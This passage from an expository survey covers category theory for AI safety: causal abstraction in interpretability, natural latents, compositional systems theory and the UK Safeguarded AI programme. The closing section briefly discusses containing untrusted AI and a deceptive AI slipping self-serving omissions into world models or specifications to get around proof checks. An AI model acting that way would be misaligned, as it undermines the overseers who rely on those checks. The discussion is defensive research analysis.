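where τ_X and τ_Y translate the detailed inputs and outputs into coarse ones. These equations again say that the maps τ form a natural transformation. One kind of abstraction assigns a detailed query to each coarse one. The other works in the opposite direction and assigns coarse interventions to specific detailed ones, often many to one. Between them, the two kinds cover several definitions that researchers had developed separately, and Lorenz and Tull say that there is still no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

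Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter kind of abstraction, in which the two models must do more than agree about every query. Each coarse mechanism also has to match a particular diagram of detailed mechanisms. According to Lorenz and Tull, Englberger and Dhami's definition needs a correction and is then equivalent to a special case of this stricter notion. Englberger and Dhami had thought their definition was equivalent to constructive abstraction, the weaker notion that most interpretability researchers use. The categorical language seems to have helped here by exposing a distinction that two authors who also use category theory had missed. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often the stricter notion applies in practice. They work at Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and also use their definition to look for classical explanations of quantum circuits.

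*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) turns a categorical definition into an algorithm. Its principle is that embedding a coarse model in the detailed one and then abstracting back should recover the coarse model exactly. In the alarm example, this means turning "hot" into some mixture of a and b and then merging them into "hot" again. The paper uses this principle, stated categorically, to set up optimisation problems for learning linear abstractions from data. It presents the work as a first step towards real applications.

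### Do interpretability researchers use it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. They might claim, for example, that one attention head (a component that moves information between words) copies earlier text. Under the standard of causal abstraction, such a claim is correct if intervening on "copying" in the simple description has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding activations in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, credits this standard to Geiger and colleagues, lists it among the field's mathematical foundations, and states the condition as interventions that commute.

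Commuting squares are therefore standard vocabulary in the field, but functors and Markov categories mostly aren't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines causal abstraction with ordinary sets and functions, and questions whether it is enough for interpretability. The problem it raises applies equally to the categorical versions. If the map from the network's activations to the simple algorithm's variables can be any function, then any algorithm can be matched to any network, because the map itself can do the computing. A commuting square is evidence about the network only if the map is restricted, for example by requiring concepts to be directions in activation space.

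Another complaint is that causal abstraction is all or nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations, and calls for more theory. Explanations of real networks are nearly always imperfect, so an error measure that adds up predictably would be useful, and Rischel and Weichwald's paper is an obvious place to look for one.

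In *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ardalan (2025) asked category theorists whether anyone had interpreted Geiger and colleagues' framework categorically. Respondents cited two papers on causal abstraction, including Rischel and Weichwald's. One participant hoped category theorists would help make AI safe by working on interpretability, but nobody mentioned a tool that does so.

Englberger and Dhami describe some existing methods in categorical terms. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, three concepts might be three directions in a two-dimensional space, so they can't all be changed independently. The functor for the network then no longer sends parallel wires to a plain product of their sets. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.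 This amounts to searching for a natural transformation to a model in which the concepts do separate. The description gives the method a precise goal, but Englberger and Dhami ran no experiments and did not derive a better way to train an autoencoder.

The most ambitious attempt is *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), by interpretability researchers, one of them at the UK AI Security Institute. It represents a network as a string diagram together with a functor that sends each box to the function it computes. An interpretation then explains each box in two ways, one based on its place in the diagram and one based on what it computes, and the two explanations must agree. If they don't, a researcher may have labelled a component without checking what it does, or described behaviour without finding the part responsible. The interpretation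 must also be detailed enough to reconstruct each component to within a tolerance ε.

By the paper's standard, the best interpretation is the shortest one that satisfies these conditions, counting the length of the diagram, its components, and the rules for interpreting them. Compressive refinement improves an explanation by redrawing the network as a different diagram with the same behaviour and a shorter description. For example, a network that recognises animals and their colours might mix the two tasks in its layers, while a redrawn diagram has separate parts for each.

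The paper's argument rests mostly on description lengths, with category theory used for bookkeeping. Its central criterion is that a refinement improves the explanation if and only if it shortens the description of the components by at least as much as it lengthens their interpretation, which is the definition of total length with the terms rearranged. The paper also guarantees that compression helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to components that are easier to interpret. This condition assumes the link between brevity and clarity that one would most like to establish. The paper acknowledges this, and says that if the assumption fails for some network, compression will fail as well.

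An interpretation that reconstructs every component exactly also reconstructs the whole. If each component is off by up to ε, however, the total error is guaranteed to stay within the sum of the component errors only if later components don't magnify earlier errors, which is the second of the two requirements on distances. Neural network layers can stretch distances, and a layer that doubles them doubles any error that reaches it. The framework therefore needs a distance that the network can't stretch, or a separate check on the whole. Gauderis and colleagues leave practical tools to future work, and suggest making the search tractable with tensor networks, which factor large arrays of numbers into small connected ones.

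### Natural latents

Alignment theorists have their own approach to abstraction. John Wentworth thinks of an abstraction as the information about a system that remains relevant far away from it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with a different hidden variable, or latent. X₁ and X₂ are independent given either latent, a condition called mediation. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what condition Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

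Alice's latent must also be redundant, meaning that we can work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent for two distant parts of the gas. We can work out the temperature from either part, and once we know it, one part gives no further information about the other.

In the exact case, Alice's latent Λ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) because it is redundant. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both are equal to Λ, Λ is independent of itself given Bob's latent. It therefore has only one possible value once Bob's latent is known, so Bob's latent determines Λ. For the converse, suppose Λ is a function of every latent that Bob might use. He could use X₁ or X₂, since each satisfies mediation trivially, so Λ is a function of X₁ and also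 of X₂, which is redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell write their proofs with causal graphs rather than category theory, but their notation is close to it. To say that X determines Y, they draw a graph in which X has arrows to two copies of Y, which means that Y is independent of itself given X. This is essentially Fritz's definition of a deterministic process. The exact theorem also doesn't seem to depend on the kind of probability used. If we replace probabilities with a record of which values are possible, independence means that the possible pairs of values form a rectangle, and equality means that they lie on the diagonal. A rectangle that lies on the diagonal is a single point, so Bob's latent again determines Alice's.

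That generalisation would be easy, but alignment probably doesn't need it. Exact natural latents are rare, and according to the paper, the interesting ones are usually approximate. In one of its examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses came up heads, and then does the same again. The two results will probably match but might not, so the majority result is only approximately redundant. The paper's theorems cover such cases by using KL divergence and entropy to measure how far each condition fails. A categorical version would have to reproduce these bounds, but Rischel and Weichwald rejected KL divergence because its errors don't compose. Perrone's combination of Markov categories with divergences seems the natural place to start.

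Some people have shown interest in such a version, but there is little work on it yet. A commenter on *Some rules for an algebra of Bayes nets*, a post about the graphical rules behind these proofs, wrote that a suitable kind of category exists but that existing work "mostly stopped at 'Bayes nets akin to string diagrams'". The commenter suspected that the graphs have a natural ordering, based on the independences they imply, that would explain the rules. Male's remark in Moby-Dick's thread about the growing use of applied category theory also covered natural latents, but Male named no paper on them.

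## Compositional systems theory: joining systems and finding agents in them

An abstraction relates two models of the same thing. Alignment researchers also need to predict what happens when people connect separate things, such as a trained model, its tools and the program that monitors it. Categorical systems theory, a branch of applied category theory, studies how systems combine. Some researchers in the field also ask when a system counts as an agent and when it has a model of its surroundings.

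Their basic object is an open system, which exchanges signals with its surroundings only through its interface, the set of inputs it accepts and outputs it produces. An engineer can therefore replace one part with another that has the same interface without redrawing the rest of the system, although the whole may then behave differently.

### A thermostat and a room

One of the simplest kinds of open system is a Moore machine. It has a set of states, an update function that gives the next state from the current state and the input, and a readout function that gives an output for each state. Here are a room and a thermostat as Moore machines:

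| | room | thermostat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| states | whole degrees from 10 to 30 | on, off |
| input | heater on or off | temperature |
| update | up one degree if the heater is on, down one if it is off, never beyond 10 or 30 | on at 19 or below, off at 21 or above, unchanged at 20 |
| readout | temperature | the state, which controls the heater |

We wire them together by sending each one's output to the other's input. The result is a single machine with 2 × 21 = 42 states and no inputs left over. If it starts with the heater off at 20 degrees, it runs like this:

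| step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heater | off | off | on | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| temperature | 20 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 20 |

Step 8 is the same as step 0, so the cycle repeats. Both machines update at the same moment, so the room responds to the thermostat's switch one step late and the temperature goes one degree past each threshold.

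### Wiring diagrams

A wiring diagram shows each part as a box inside a larger box for the whole, with wires showing where each input comes from. Mathematically, it is a pair of functions, one giving the whole's outputs from the parts' outputs, and the other giving the parts' inputs from the parts' outputs and the whole's inputs. Category theorists call such a pair a lens. A Moore machine is also a lens, because its readout gives outputs from states, and its update gives next states from states and inputs. Composing the two lenses gives the connected machine, so a single operation covers every way of wiring machines together.

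The outer box can itself be a part in a larger diagram. An operad describes this nesting. Corfield (2025), in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, explains an operad as a collection of operations, each with several inputs and one output, where the output of one can become an input of another. Here, each wiring diagram is an operation that takes several machines and returns one. The laws of an operad guarantee that wiring the parts together in stages gives the same machine as wiring them all at once.

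Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, give an example with two counters modulo 2. Each counter has state 0 or 1, which it outputs. It changes state when its input is 1 and keeps its state when its input is 0. The outside input goes to a units counter, whose output goes to a twos counter. If the outside input is always 1, the pair cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11.

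Libkind and Myers call the result a counter modulo 4, but it counts correctly only while every input is 1. If the state is 01 and the input is 0, the twos counter still receives a 1 from the units counter and flips, so the number goes from 1 to 3 although nothing was added. The twos counter should flip only if the outside input and the units digit are both 1, but the diagram doesn't send it the outside input.

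### Counting steady states

A compositionality theorem would let us find such a fault from the parts alone. *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (Spivak, 2015) proves one about steady states, the states that a machine never leaves while its input stays the same. Each machine gets a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. Each entry is the number of steady states the machine has for that input and output.

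In Spivak's example, a machine with four states takes an input T or F and shows a colour. Its steady states are:

| | red | blue | green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The colour goes to a machine with three states that shows "up" or "down":

| | up | down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 2 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrices gives the steady states of the connected machine:

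| | up | down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | 1 | 0 |
| F | 4 | 0 |

The connected machine has twelve states, five of them steady. All five show "up", one under T and four under F. (Spivak's commentary misreads the product and has four of them showing "down" and all five under T.)

Multiplication works because the pair is steady exactly when the colour machine is steady under the outside input and the up/down machine is steady under the colour it receives. Under F, the colour machine has two steady states showing blue, and for each of them the up/down machine has two steady states, which makes four. Other ways of wiring machines correspond to other matrix operations. Placing machines side by side gives the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Feeding an output back into an input gives a partial trace, which adds up the entries where the two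 agree.

The theorem shows that the pair of counters is not a true counter modulo 4. A counter modulo 2 has one steady state for each output under input 0 and none under input 1, so its matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the matrix for the pair, which is the same. The pair therefore has two steady states under input 0, whereas a counter modulo 4 would have four.

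It also shows that the heated room never settles. With the heater on, the room is steady only at 30 degrees, but at that temperature the thermostat is steady only when off. With the heater off, the room is steady only at 10 degrees, but there the thermostat is steady only when on. Each pairing contributes 1 × 0, so the total number of steady states is zero. Since the combined system has finitely many states, it must end up in a repeating cycle from any starting state.

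A matrix of steady states can be much smaller than a full table of a system's behaviour. Spivak's example is a network of six neurons, each with three states, and four input wires, each carrying one of two signals. The full table has 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 rows (printed as 11,648 in the paper), while the matrix is 16 by 16.

Spivak treats machines and matrices as two functors on wiring diagrams. The theorem is a commuting square, meaning that connecting the machines and then counting steady states gives the same result as counting first and then combining the matrices. It also has a short proof without categories. In a steady state, every wire carries a constant value. For each way of assigning values to the wires, each machine can be in any of its steady states for those values, independently of the others. Multiplying the machines' counts and adding over all assignments gives the total. The result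 therefore doesn't pass the test for proof, although the categorical version makes "every wiring diagram" precise and includes a check that nesting is consistent. Spivak proves similar theorems for Euler's method, which approximates continuous change in small steps, and for the linear stability of steady states.

### What the parts don't settle

A system can have a steady state that it never reaches. For safety, it often matters more which states the system can reach, and this is much harder to work out from its parts.

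Suppose an airlock has two doors on timers. The inner door is open at seconds 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the outer door at seconds 2, 4, 6 and so on, so they are never open together. If the outer door is instead open at seconds 2, 5, 8 and so on, both doors are open at second 5. Either way, each door can reach the same two states, open and closed. So knowing which states each door can reach isn't enough to determine whether both can be open at once, even though no wire connects them.

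The parts and the wiring do determine the whole, because they determine its update function. But a summary of each part may leave out something that matters for the whole, which here is the timing. A cautious check would assume that every combination of the parts' reachable states can occur. If none of these combinations is dangerous, the system is safe, but the original airlock would also fail this check.

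Other summaries make the combined system look safer than it is. Suppose a file server lets anyone with account A get into account B, and anyone with account C get into account D, while a mail server lets anyone with account B get into account C. On either server alone, nobody can get from A to D. With both, an intruder can go from A to B on the file server, to C on the mail server, and to D back on the file server. If the auditors work out which accounts an intruder starting from A can reach on the file server, and then what those accounts open on the mail server, they find C but miss D.

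Corfield describes such cases with lax functors, which preserve composition in only one direction. Every route the auditors find by combining results for the parts exists in the whole, but the whole may have others. To show that a route doesn't exist, as a safety argument must, they need the other direction, that every route in the whole can be found by combining those results. The auditors could go back and forth between the servers until they found nothing new, but that amounts to searching the whole network of accounts.

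Libkind and Myers accept that one can't always characterise the behaviour of a whole from its parts. They suggest deriving what one can from the parts, then studying how the behaviour of the whole differs. So even if every component of an AI system has passed a test, we can't infer that the whole system would pass unless there is a compositionality theorem for the property tested.

### Assumptions and guarantees

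Engineers have a standard way to get such a theorem for some safety properties, called assume-guarantee reasoning. For each part, they state which of its states are safe, what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Then they check two conditions:

- If the state is safe and the input satisfies the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee.

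In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) noticed that these conditions have the same shape as a Moore machine's update and readout. A machine with such a certificate is itself a Moore machine, in a category whose objects are sets with some elements marked as acceptable. A wiring diagram has a certificate when the parts' guarantees and the whole's assumption together imply the parts' assumptions, and the parts' guarantees imply the whole's guarantee. Composing lenses in the new category then gives the rule that certified parts in a certified wiring diagram form a certified whole. The proof that machines compose therefore also proves that their certificates compose.

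In our thermostat example, the temperature stays between 18 and 22, but separate certificates for the thermostat and the room cannot prove it. They allow every combination of a safe thermostat state and a safe temperature. Both "on" and "off" have to be safe, since the thermostat uses both, and the safe temperatures have to include 18. That allows "off at 18", which leads to 17. The real system never reaches "off at 18", but proving this requires tracking the thermostat state and the temperature together.

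The certificate works if the thermostat responds without delay, turning the heater on at 19 or below and off at 20 or above. The thermostat then has no state of its own and becomes part of the wiring. The room's certificate assumes only that the heater is on at 18 and off at 22, which the wiring ensures. So how we divide a system into parts affects what we can prove about it.

### Why DOTS has two kinds of arrow

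Libkind and Myers's double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), funded by the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, is a common framework for many kinds of open system. To specify a kind of system, one must define the systems, their interfaces, how interfaces can interact, how systems combine through an interaction, and the maps between systems and between interfaces. One must also state when maps between parts combine into a map between wholes.

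Operads describe well how systems combine, but they leave out maps between systems. Earlier authors had added maps between systems with the same interface, or between systems whose interfaces divide into inputs and outputs. Libkind and Myers wanted maps between systems with different interfaces, and interactions that don't require such a division, so they use a double category, which has two kinds of arrow. "Loose" arrows represent interactions, which build bigger systems, and "tight" arrows represent maps, which compare systems. Squares with loose arrows on two opposite sides and tight arrows on the other two represent compatibility between interactions and maps.

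One of their examples, from epidemiology, uses Petri nets, which are diagrams of stocks and the events that convert them. In one net, a susceptible person and an infected person become two infected people, and in another, an infected person becomes a recovered one. Joining the two nets at "infected" is composition in the loose direction, and it gives the standard model of an epidemic with recovery. A tight map can merge "recovered" with "susceptible", giving a simpler model of a disease that people can catch again.

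Tight maps also describe behaviour. A clock can be modelled as a machine whose states are the whole numbers and which moves from n to n + 1 at every step. A map from this clock to another machine is a trajectory of that machine. It gives a state and an input for every time, so that each state and input lead to the next state. For example, the counter modulo 2 with constant input 1 has the trajectory 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A steady state is a map from a machine with only one state, and the thermostat's cycle is a map from a clock that returns to zero after eight steps. If a counter modulo 4 shows only whether its number is odd or even, two different trajectories can look identical from outside. These are two different maps with the same effect on the interface.

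The definition of a map between systems should let the translation of inputs depend on the system's state. For example, there should be a map from the thermostat and room together to the thermostat alone, which discards the temperature. The thermostat needs a temperature as input, but the combined system has no inputs, so the temperature has to come from its state. A simpler definition that translates inputs using only other inputs would rule out this map. The categorical language is useful here because it settles a choice that an informal phrase such as "a map that respects the dynamics" leaves open.

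DOTS is mostly an organising framework, and its theorems are largely constructions that produce a complete theory of systems from a small amount of data. They cover systems that combine by gluing, by sharing variables or by passing signals, including Petri nets, Moore machines and systems of differential equations. Because the constructions are close to functors, a suitable map between two sets of data gives a translation between two kinds of system. Libkind and Myers leave for later the general theorems that would derive the trajectories or steady states of a whole from those of its parts, though Myers had worked out much of this in an earlier manuscript. They also leave open exactly how their structures relate to the double operads in the title.

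Corfield points to CatColab, the Topos Institute's web application for building scientific models collaboratively. In its design, a small double category specifies a kind of model, and suitable functors from it are the models of that kind. In principle, this lets developers add a new kind of diagram by describing it instead of writing a new editor.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function lets us show that a system is stable without solving its equations. It assigns each state a number, like energy, that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls over time. Corfield describes it as a map from the system to a simple stable one. For example, if dx/dt = −x, then V = x² satisfies dV/dt = −2V. Running the system and then squaring gives the same number as squaring first and then running dV/dt = −2V, so the diagram commutes. More often V satisfies an inequality, so the comparison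 holds in only one direction.

Connecting two stable systems can produce an unstable one. The systems dx/dt = −x + 2y, with input y, and dy/dt = −y + 2x, with input x, each return to zero if their input is zero. But if we connect them and start both at 1, x and y stay equal, so dx/dt = x and both grow by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

Capucci and Myers adapt their certificates to this problem. They use input-to-state stability, Eduardo Sontag's condition that a system eventually stays close to its resting point if its input is small. For dx/dt = −x + a with input a, the function φ = x² satisfies

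dφ/dt ≤ a² − φ.

The input can push φ up, but −φ pulls it back. Now let x be the input of another system, dy/dt = −y + x. With ψ = y², we get dψ/dt ≤ φ − ψ. If we add the two inequalities, φ cancels, and the bound a² − ψ no longer forces x to shrink. If we count φ twice, we get

d(2φ + ψ)/dt ≤ 2a² − φ − ψ,

which pulls both x and y back. Capucci and Myers call the spare pull "slack", and their theorem requires enough of it to be left after the systems are connected. The unstable loop has too little. Its inequalities are dφ/dt ≤ 4ψ − φ and dψ/dt ≤ 4φ − ψ, so the weight on φ would have to be both more than 4 times and less than a quarter of the weight on ψ.

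Capucci and Myers give a single rule for certificates that covers both differential equations and machines with discrete states, though differential equations needed a separate construction because the general one didn't apply. As an example, they recover a result control theorists already knew, that connecting input-to-state stable systems in series gives another input-to-state stable system. By the test for transfer, the work is promising but unfinished, because they haven't yet derived a stability result that was new to control theorists. They leave practical tools for future work.

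### Reading goals into a machine

Nothing described so far distinguishes an agent from any other system. Neil Ghani, Jules Hedges and colleagues developed open games, in which the modeller assumes from the start which parts are agents. An open game is a piece of a game with an interface. Observations and moves pass forward through it, and payoffs pass backward from the rest of the game, much as in a lens. Each player's best responses depend on the rest of the game, and one can build a large game from small ones and use these best responses to work out its equilibria. Categorical cybernetics extends the approach to other systems with a controller, including machine learning systems, where the training process chooses the parameters. In both approaches, the modeller specifies the goals.

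Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when we can consistently interpret a machine with no stated goal as having one. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a hidden state. At each step, the agent takes an action, gets a reward and receives a signal with partial information about the hidden state. The best policy depends only on the agent's beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states.

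To interpret a Moore machine as solving a POMDP, we assign a belief to each of the machine's states. When an input moves the machine to a new state, that state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives by updating the old state's belief on the input. The machine's output in each state must also be an optimal action for that state's belief. Biehl and Virgo propose to use the word "agent" for a machine together with a POMDP it can be interpreted as solving.

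In one example, which they built from a known solution to a POMDP, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of the first of two hidden states. One of the two possible inputs moves the machine from 0 to 0.25. Bayes' rule also gives 0.25, because in the model the hidden state is equally likely to change or stay the same, and the input is then three times as likely in the second hidden state as in the first.

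Biehl and Virgo deliberately require the interpretation to be consistent but not correct, because an agent can reason well from a wrong model. The hidden states don't have to exist, and the machine never receives the rewards. As a result, the definition excludes almost nothing. Any Moore machine whose updates aren't random counts as an agent whose goal is to produce the outputs it already produces. To interpret it this way, we let the hidden state be the machine's own state, treat the machine as certain of that state, and set the reward to 1 when the output is the one the machine would produce in that state and 0 otherwise. Under this interpretation, the machine updates its beliefs correctly and acts optimally.

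The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which inspired the work, avoids this because it treats something as an agent only if doing so improves our predictions. An interpretation that copies the machine doesn't improve them. A useful test for agency in a neural network would need to restore a similar requirement, for example that the goal be much simpler than the machine. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition as one possible example, and it is further limited by requiring exact Bayesian updating. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead interprets only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states.

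### The internal model principle

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in a paper's title that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this were true in a strong sense, we could expect any capable AI system to contain a model of the world. Their theorem doesn't prove this, as Baez and Wentworth have both pointed out. It covers only regulators that are no more complex than necessary. Control theorists have a more careful version, the internal model principle.

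Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate it with ideas from categorical systems theory. There is an environment that nothing else influences, a "plant" that the environment disturbs, and a controller that sees the plant's whole state and acts on it. Somebody also specifies a set of target states for the environment and plant. Besides this set-up, the principle needs three assumptions:

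- From every starting state, the system eventually enters the target set and stays there.
- Once the system has settled, the controller's state changes in a fixed way that doesn't depend on what it sees.
- Once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

Suppose the machinery in a factory hall cycles through phases 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gives off heat in phases 1 and 3. A controller synchronised with it alternates between "cool" and "rest". Mapping phases 1 and 3 to "cool" and phases 2 and 4 to "rest" gives a commuting square, because the result is the same whether the mapping comes before or after a step of time. Baltieri and colleagues say that one system models another if a map of this kind reaches every state of the model. Under the first two assumptions, the settled controller models the whole settled system, including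 itself. If the third also holds, it models the environment. Baltieri and colleagues find the third assumption strong and hard to justify in practice.

A new theorem by Baltieri and colleagues connects this to beliefs. If we run the map backwards, "cool" stands for the belief that the phase is 1 or 3, and "rest" for the belief that it is 2 or 4. They prove that any model of this kind gives a consistent Bayesian interpretation that uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. To do this, they define Bayesian updating in string diagrams that make sense in any Markov category, and then choose the one without probabilities. This passes the test for transfer in a modest way, since a notion from statistics gives a new reading of an old theorem in control theory. One could also prove the result directly with sets in a few lines, so the proof didn't need category theory.

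The beliefs are very limited, because they never respond to observations and no two of them overlap. The assumptions also exclude ordinary devices, including our thermostat. It violates the second assumption because "off" in its cycle leads sometimes to "off" and sometimes to "on", depending on the temperature.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop these assumptions. They call an agent a good regulator if a chosen "good set" of joint states of agent and environment contains a non-empty subset that the system never leaves. The eight states of the thermostat's cycle form such a subset. In the cycle, "on" occurs with temperatures from 18 to 21, and "off" with temperatures from 19 to 22. If we treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs about the temperature, they are always true while the system stays in the cycle, and they change as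 the thermostat responds to its input. Virgo and colleagues prove that we can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs that it updates in this way. The model these beliefs form may be trivial, which is how they explain why some robots and simple organisms succeed at a task with no apparent model of it.

Both theorems take the target set and the good set as inputs, so they don't identify a system's goal. Virgo and colleagues say explicitly that the observer imposes the good set on the system. The thermostat's cycle stays between 18 and 22 degrees, and therefore also between 15 and 30, so the thermostat is a good regulator for both ranges. The theorems derive a model from a goal and success at it, but an alignment researcher looking at a trained network has to infer its goal from its behaviour.

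## Safeguarded AI: the largest funded test

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its teams are building software to describe systems precisely and check proofs about them. Many of the teams chose category theory as the foundation.

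### A model, a specification and a proof

The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). He was dissatisfied with the usual ways of testing AI, in which evaluators put a finite list of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, or skilled people try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Any problem they find is real, but if they find none, they have learned little about the situations they didn't try.

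Dalrymple wanted bounds that hold for infinitely many starting conditions. This requires three things: a mathematical model of the environment (a "world model"), a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable and how likely they are allowed to be, and a proof certificate, which a simple program can check to confirm that a design meets the specification.

Suppose an AI system designs a valve controller for a water tank. The water level is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the tank overflows at 10. In the world model, this controller makes the level rise by one each hour with probability 1/3. Otherwise the level falls by one, or stays at 0 if the tank is empty. The specification is that a tank that starts empty has at most a 1% chance of overflowing within 24 hours.

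The AI system supplies the function V(n) = 2^(n−10) as its certificate, which gives a danger score for each level n. At levels 1 to 9, the score stays the same on average over the next hour, because 1/3 × 2V(n) + 2/3 × V(n)/2 = V(n). At level 0, it rises on average by a third of V(0), or 1/3072. An empty tank starts with a score of 1/1024. If we freeze the score of any tank that overflows, the average after 24 hours is therefore at most 1/1024 + 24/3072 = 9/1024. An overflowing tank has a score of 1 and no score is negative, so the chance of an overflow is at most the average score, about 0.9%, and the design passes.

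Finding V may be hard, but checking it takes ten short calculations, one for each level below 10. V is a barrier certificate, one of several kinds of certificate that Dalrymple lists. A powerful but untrusted AI system can search for V, while the checker stays small enough for people to verify.

However, the proof only covers the model. If the real tank's level rises with probability 1/2 because it rains more than the modellers assumed, the chance of an overflow is about 6.6%, but the certificate still passes. People therefore have to audit the world model. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) describes building one by hand as "an absolutely monumental task of industrial-scale ontology". Dalrymple planned for AI assistants to draft the models under the supervision of experts in each field.

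### Checking designs instead of goals

In the tank example, the checker would reject an invalid certificate whatever the AI system's goals, even if they were unknown or hostile. Natural latents and the theories of agency in earlier sections instead aim to find out what a system's concepts and goals are. In the discussion below *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, John Baez compared powerful AI to a genie and said that Dalrymple was trying to design its box, not the genie. In Moby-Dick's thread on alignment, Baez described the programme as "not exactly about 'AI alignment'".

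Dalrymple has in mind a period when AI systems are too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to let people talk to, but not yet too capable to contain. People would use a contained system to design special-purpose products, each with a guarantee for a particular context of use. This approach suits a tank or a power grid, for which engineers can specify what counts as harm, but there is no comparable specification for a general assistant that talks to the public about anything.

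A deceptive system could also do damage despite containment. It can't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it may have helped write the world model or the specification, where an omission that suits it would be hard to spot. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, accepts that AI systems have to be fairly trustworthy for it to work well. The first open question in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis she published in May 2026, is how far alignment methods will keep working as AI improves.

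### Why the designers chose categories

Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to fit together. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, for example, so a model of an epidemic should connect to a model of the power grid. But modellers describe some systems with differential equations and others with Markov processes or Petri nets, and many real systems need a mix of these. Choosing one language for the programme would have excluded whatever that language describes badly. Dalrymple proposed a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can define such languages and combine models written in them. He named category theory as the method for this part of the work.

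Ammann gives a similar reason. Petri nets, electronic circuits and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one system could store them all and support reasoning about their combinations. This is a good argument for category theory as a shared language. But a shared format does not ensure that a guarantee about one model still holds when it is combined with another, as the unstable loop in the previous section showed. Extending guarantees to combined models requires compositionality theorems.

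The programme has produced at least one such result. At its first workshop, in December 2023, participants asked whether they could build a safety proof for a composite system from proofs about its components, and whether this was related to "rely/guarantee" reasoning, a close relative of assume-guarantee reasoning. In a 2026 paper on Lyapunov functions, Capucci and Myers answer yes for the systems they cover, and Ammann includes the paper in her reading list.

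Another of the workshop's questions concerns uncertainty. Dalrymple wanted the models to include both events with known probabilities and events for which nobody can give odds, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and an unpredictable opponent picks heads or tails. If the opponent picks before the toss, the pick matches the coin with probability 1/2. If the opponent picks after seeing the result, the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1.

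The order of the two events therefore matters even if no wire in the diagram connects them. This violates the interchange law, which lets us slide boxes past each other in a string diagram. The standard ways of combining the two kinds of uncertainty all have this problem, which workshop participants called "very inconvenient" for probabilistic programming. They suggested naming each uncertain choice, so that a model records what the choice can depend on. Here category theory helps identify exactly what goes wrong, but it doesn't supply the fix.

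### The theory projects

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects. Baez's 2025 list of categorical projects includes nine of them, and two more are clearly categorical from their titles, one on string diagrams for probabilistic logic and one on profunctors, which generalise functors. So at least half of the projects used category theory. Among the others, Mirco Giacobbe's team in Birmingham worked on certificates related to the one in the tank example, and Vanessa Kosoy's project applied learning theory to AI safety.

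Together, the teams were to produce one "dissertation-length definition" of languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and certificates. These are the nine projects on Baez's list, with their status in August 2026:

| Leader | Planned contribution | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David Jaz Myers | A framework for models that people and computers design together, with file formats for storing them | Active |
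| Matteo Capucci | A way to classify and connect the logics used for specifications | Active |
| Sam Staton | Categorical probability with bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour | Active |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Diagrams for Petri nets that switch between modes of operation | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi | Methods for putting numerical bounds on the behaviour of black boxes | Active |
| David Corfield | Conceptual tools for the other teams, from logic and the study of causality | Active |
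| Fabio Zanasi | Complete sets of rules for string diagrams of random processes | Closed |
| Ohad Kammar | A calculus for random processes, in which other teams' formalisms could be embedded | Closed |
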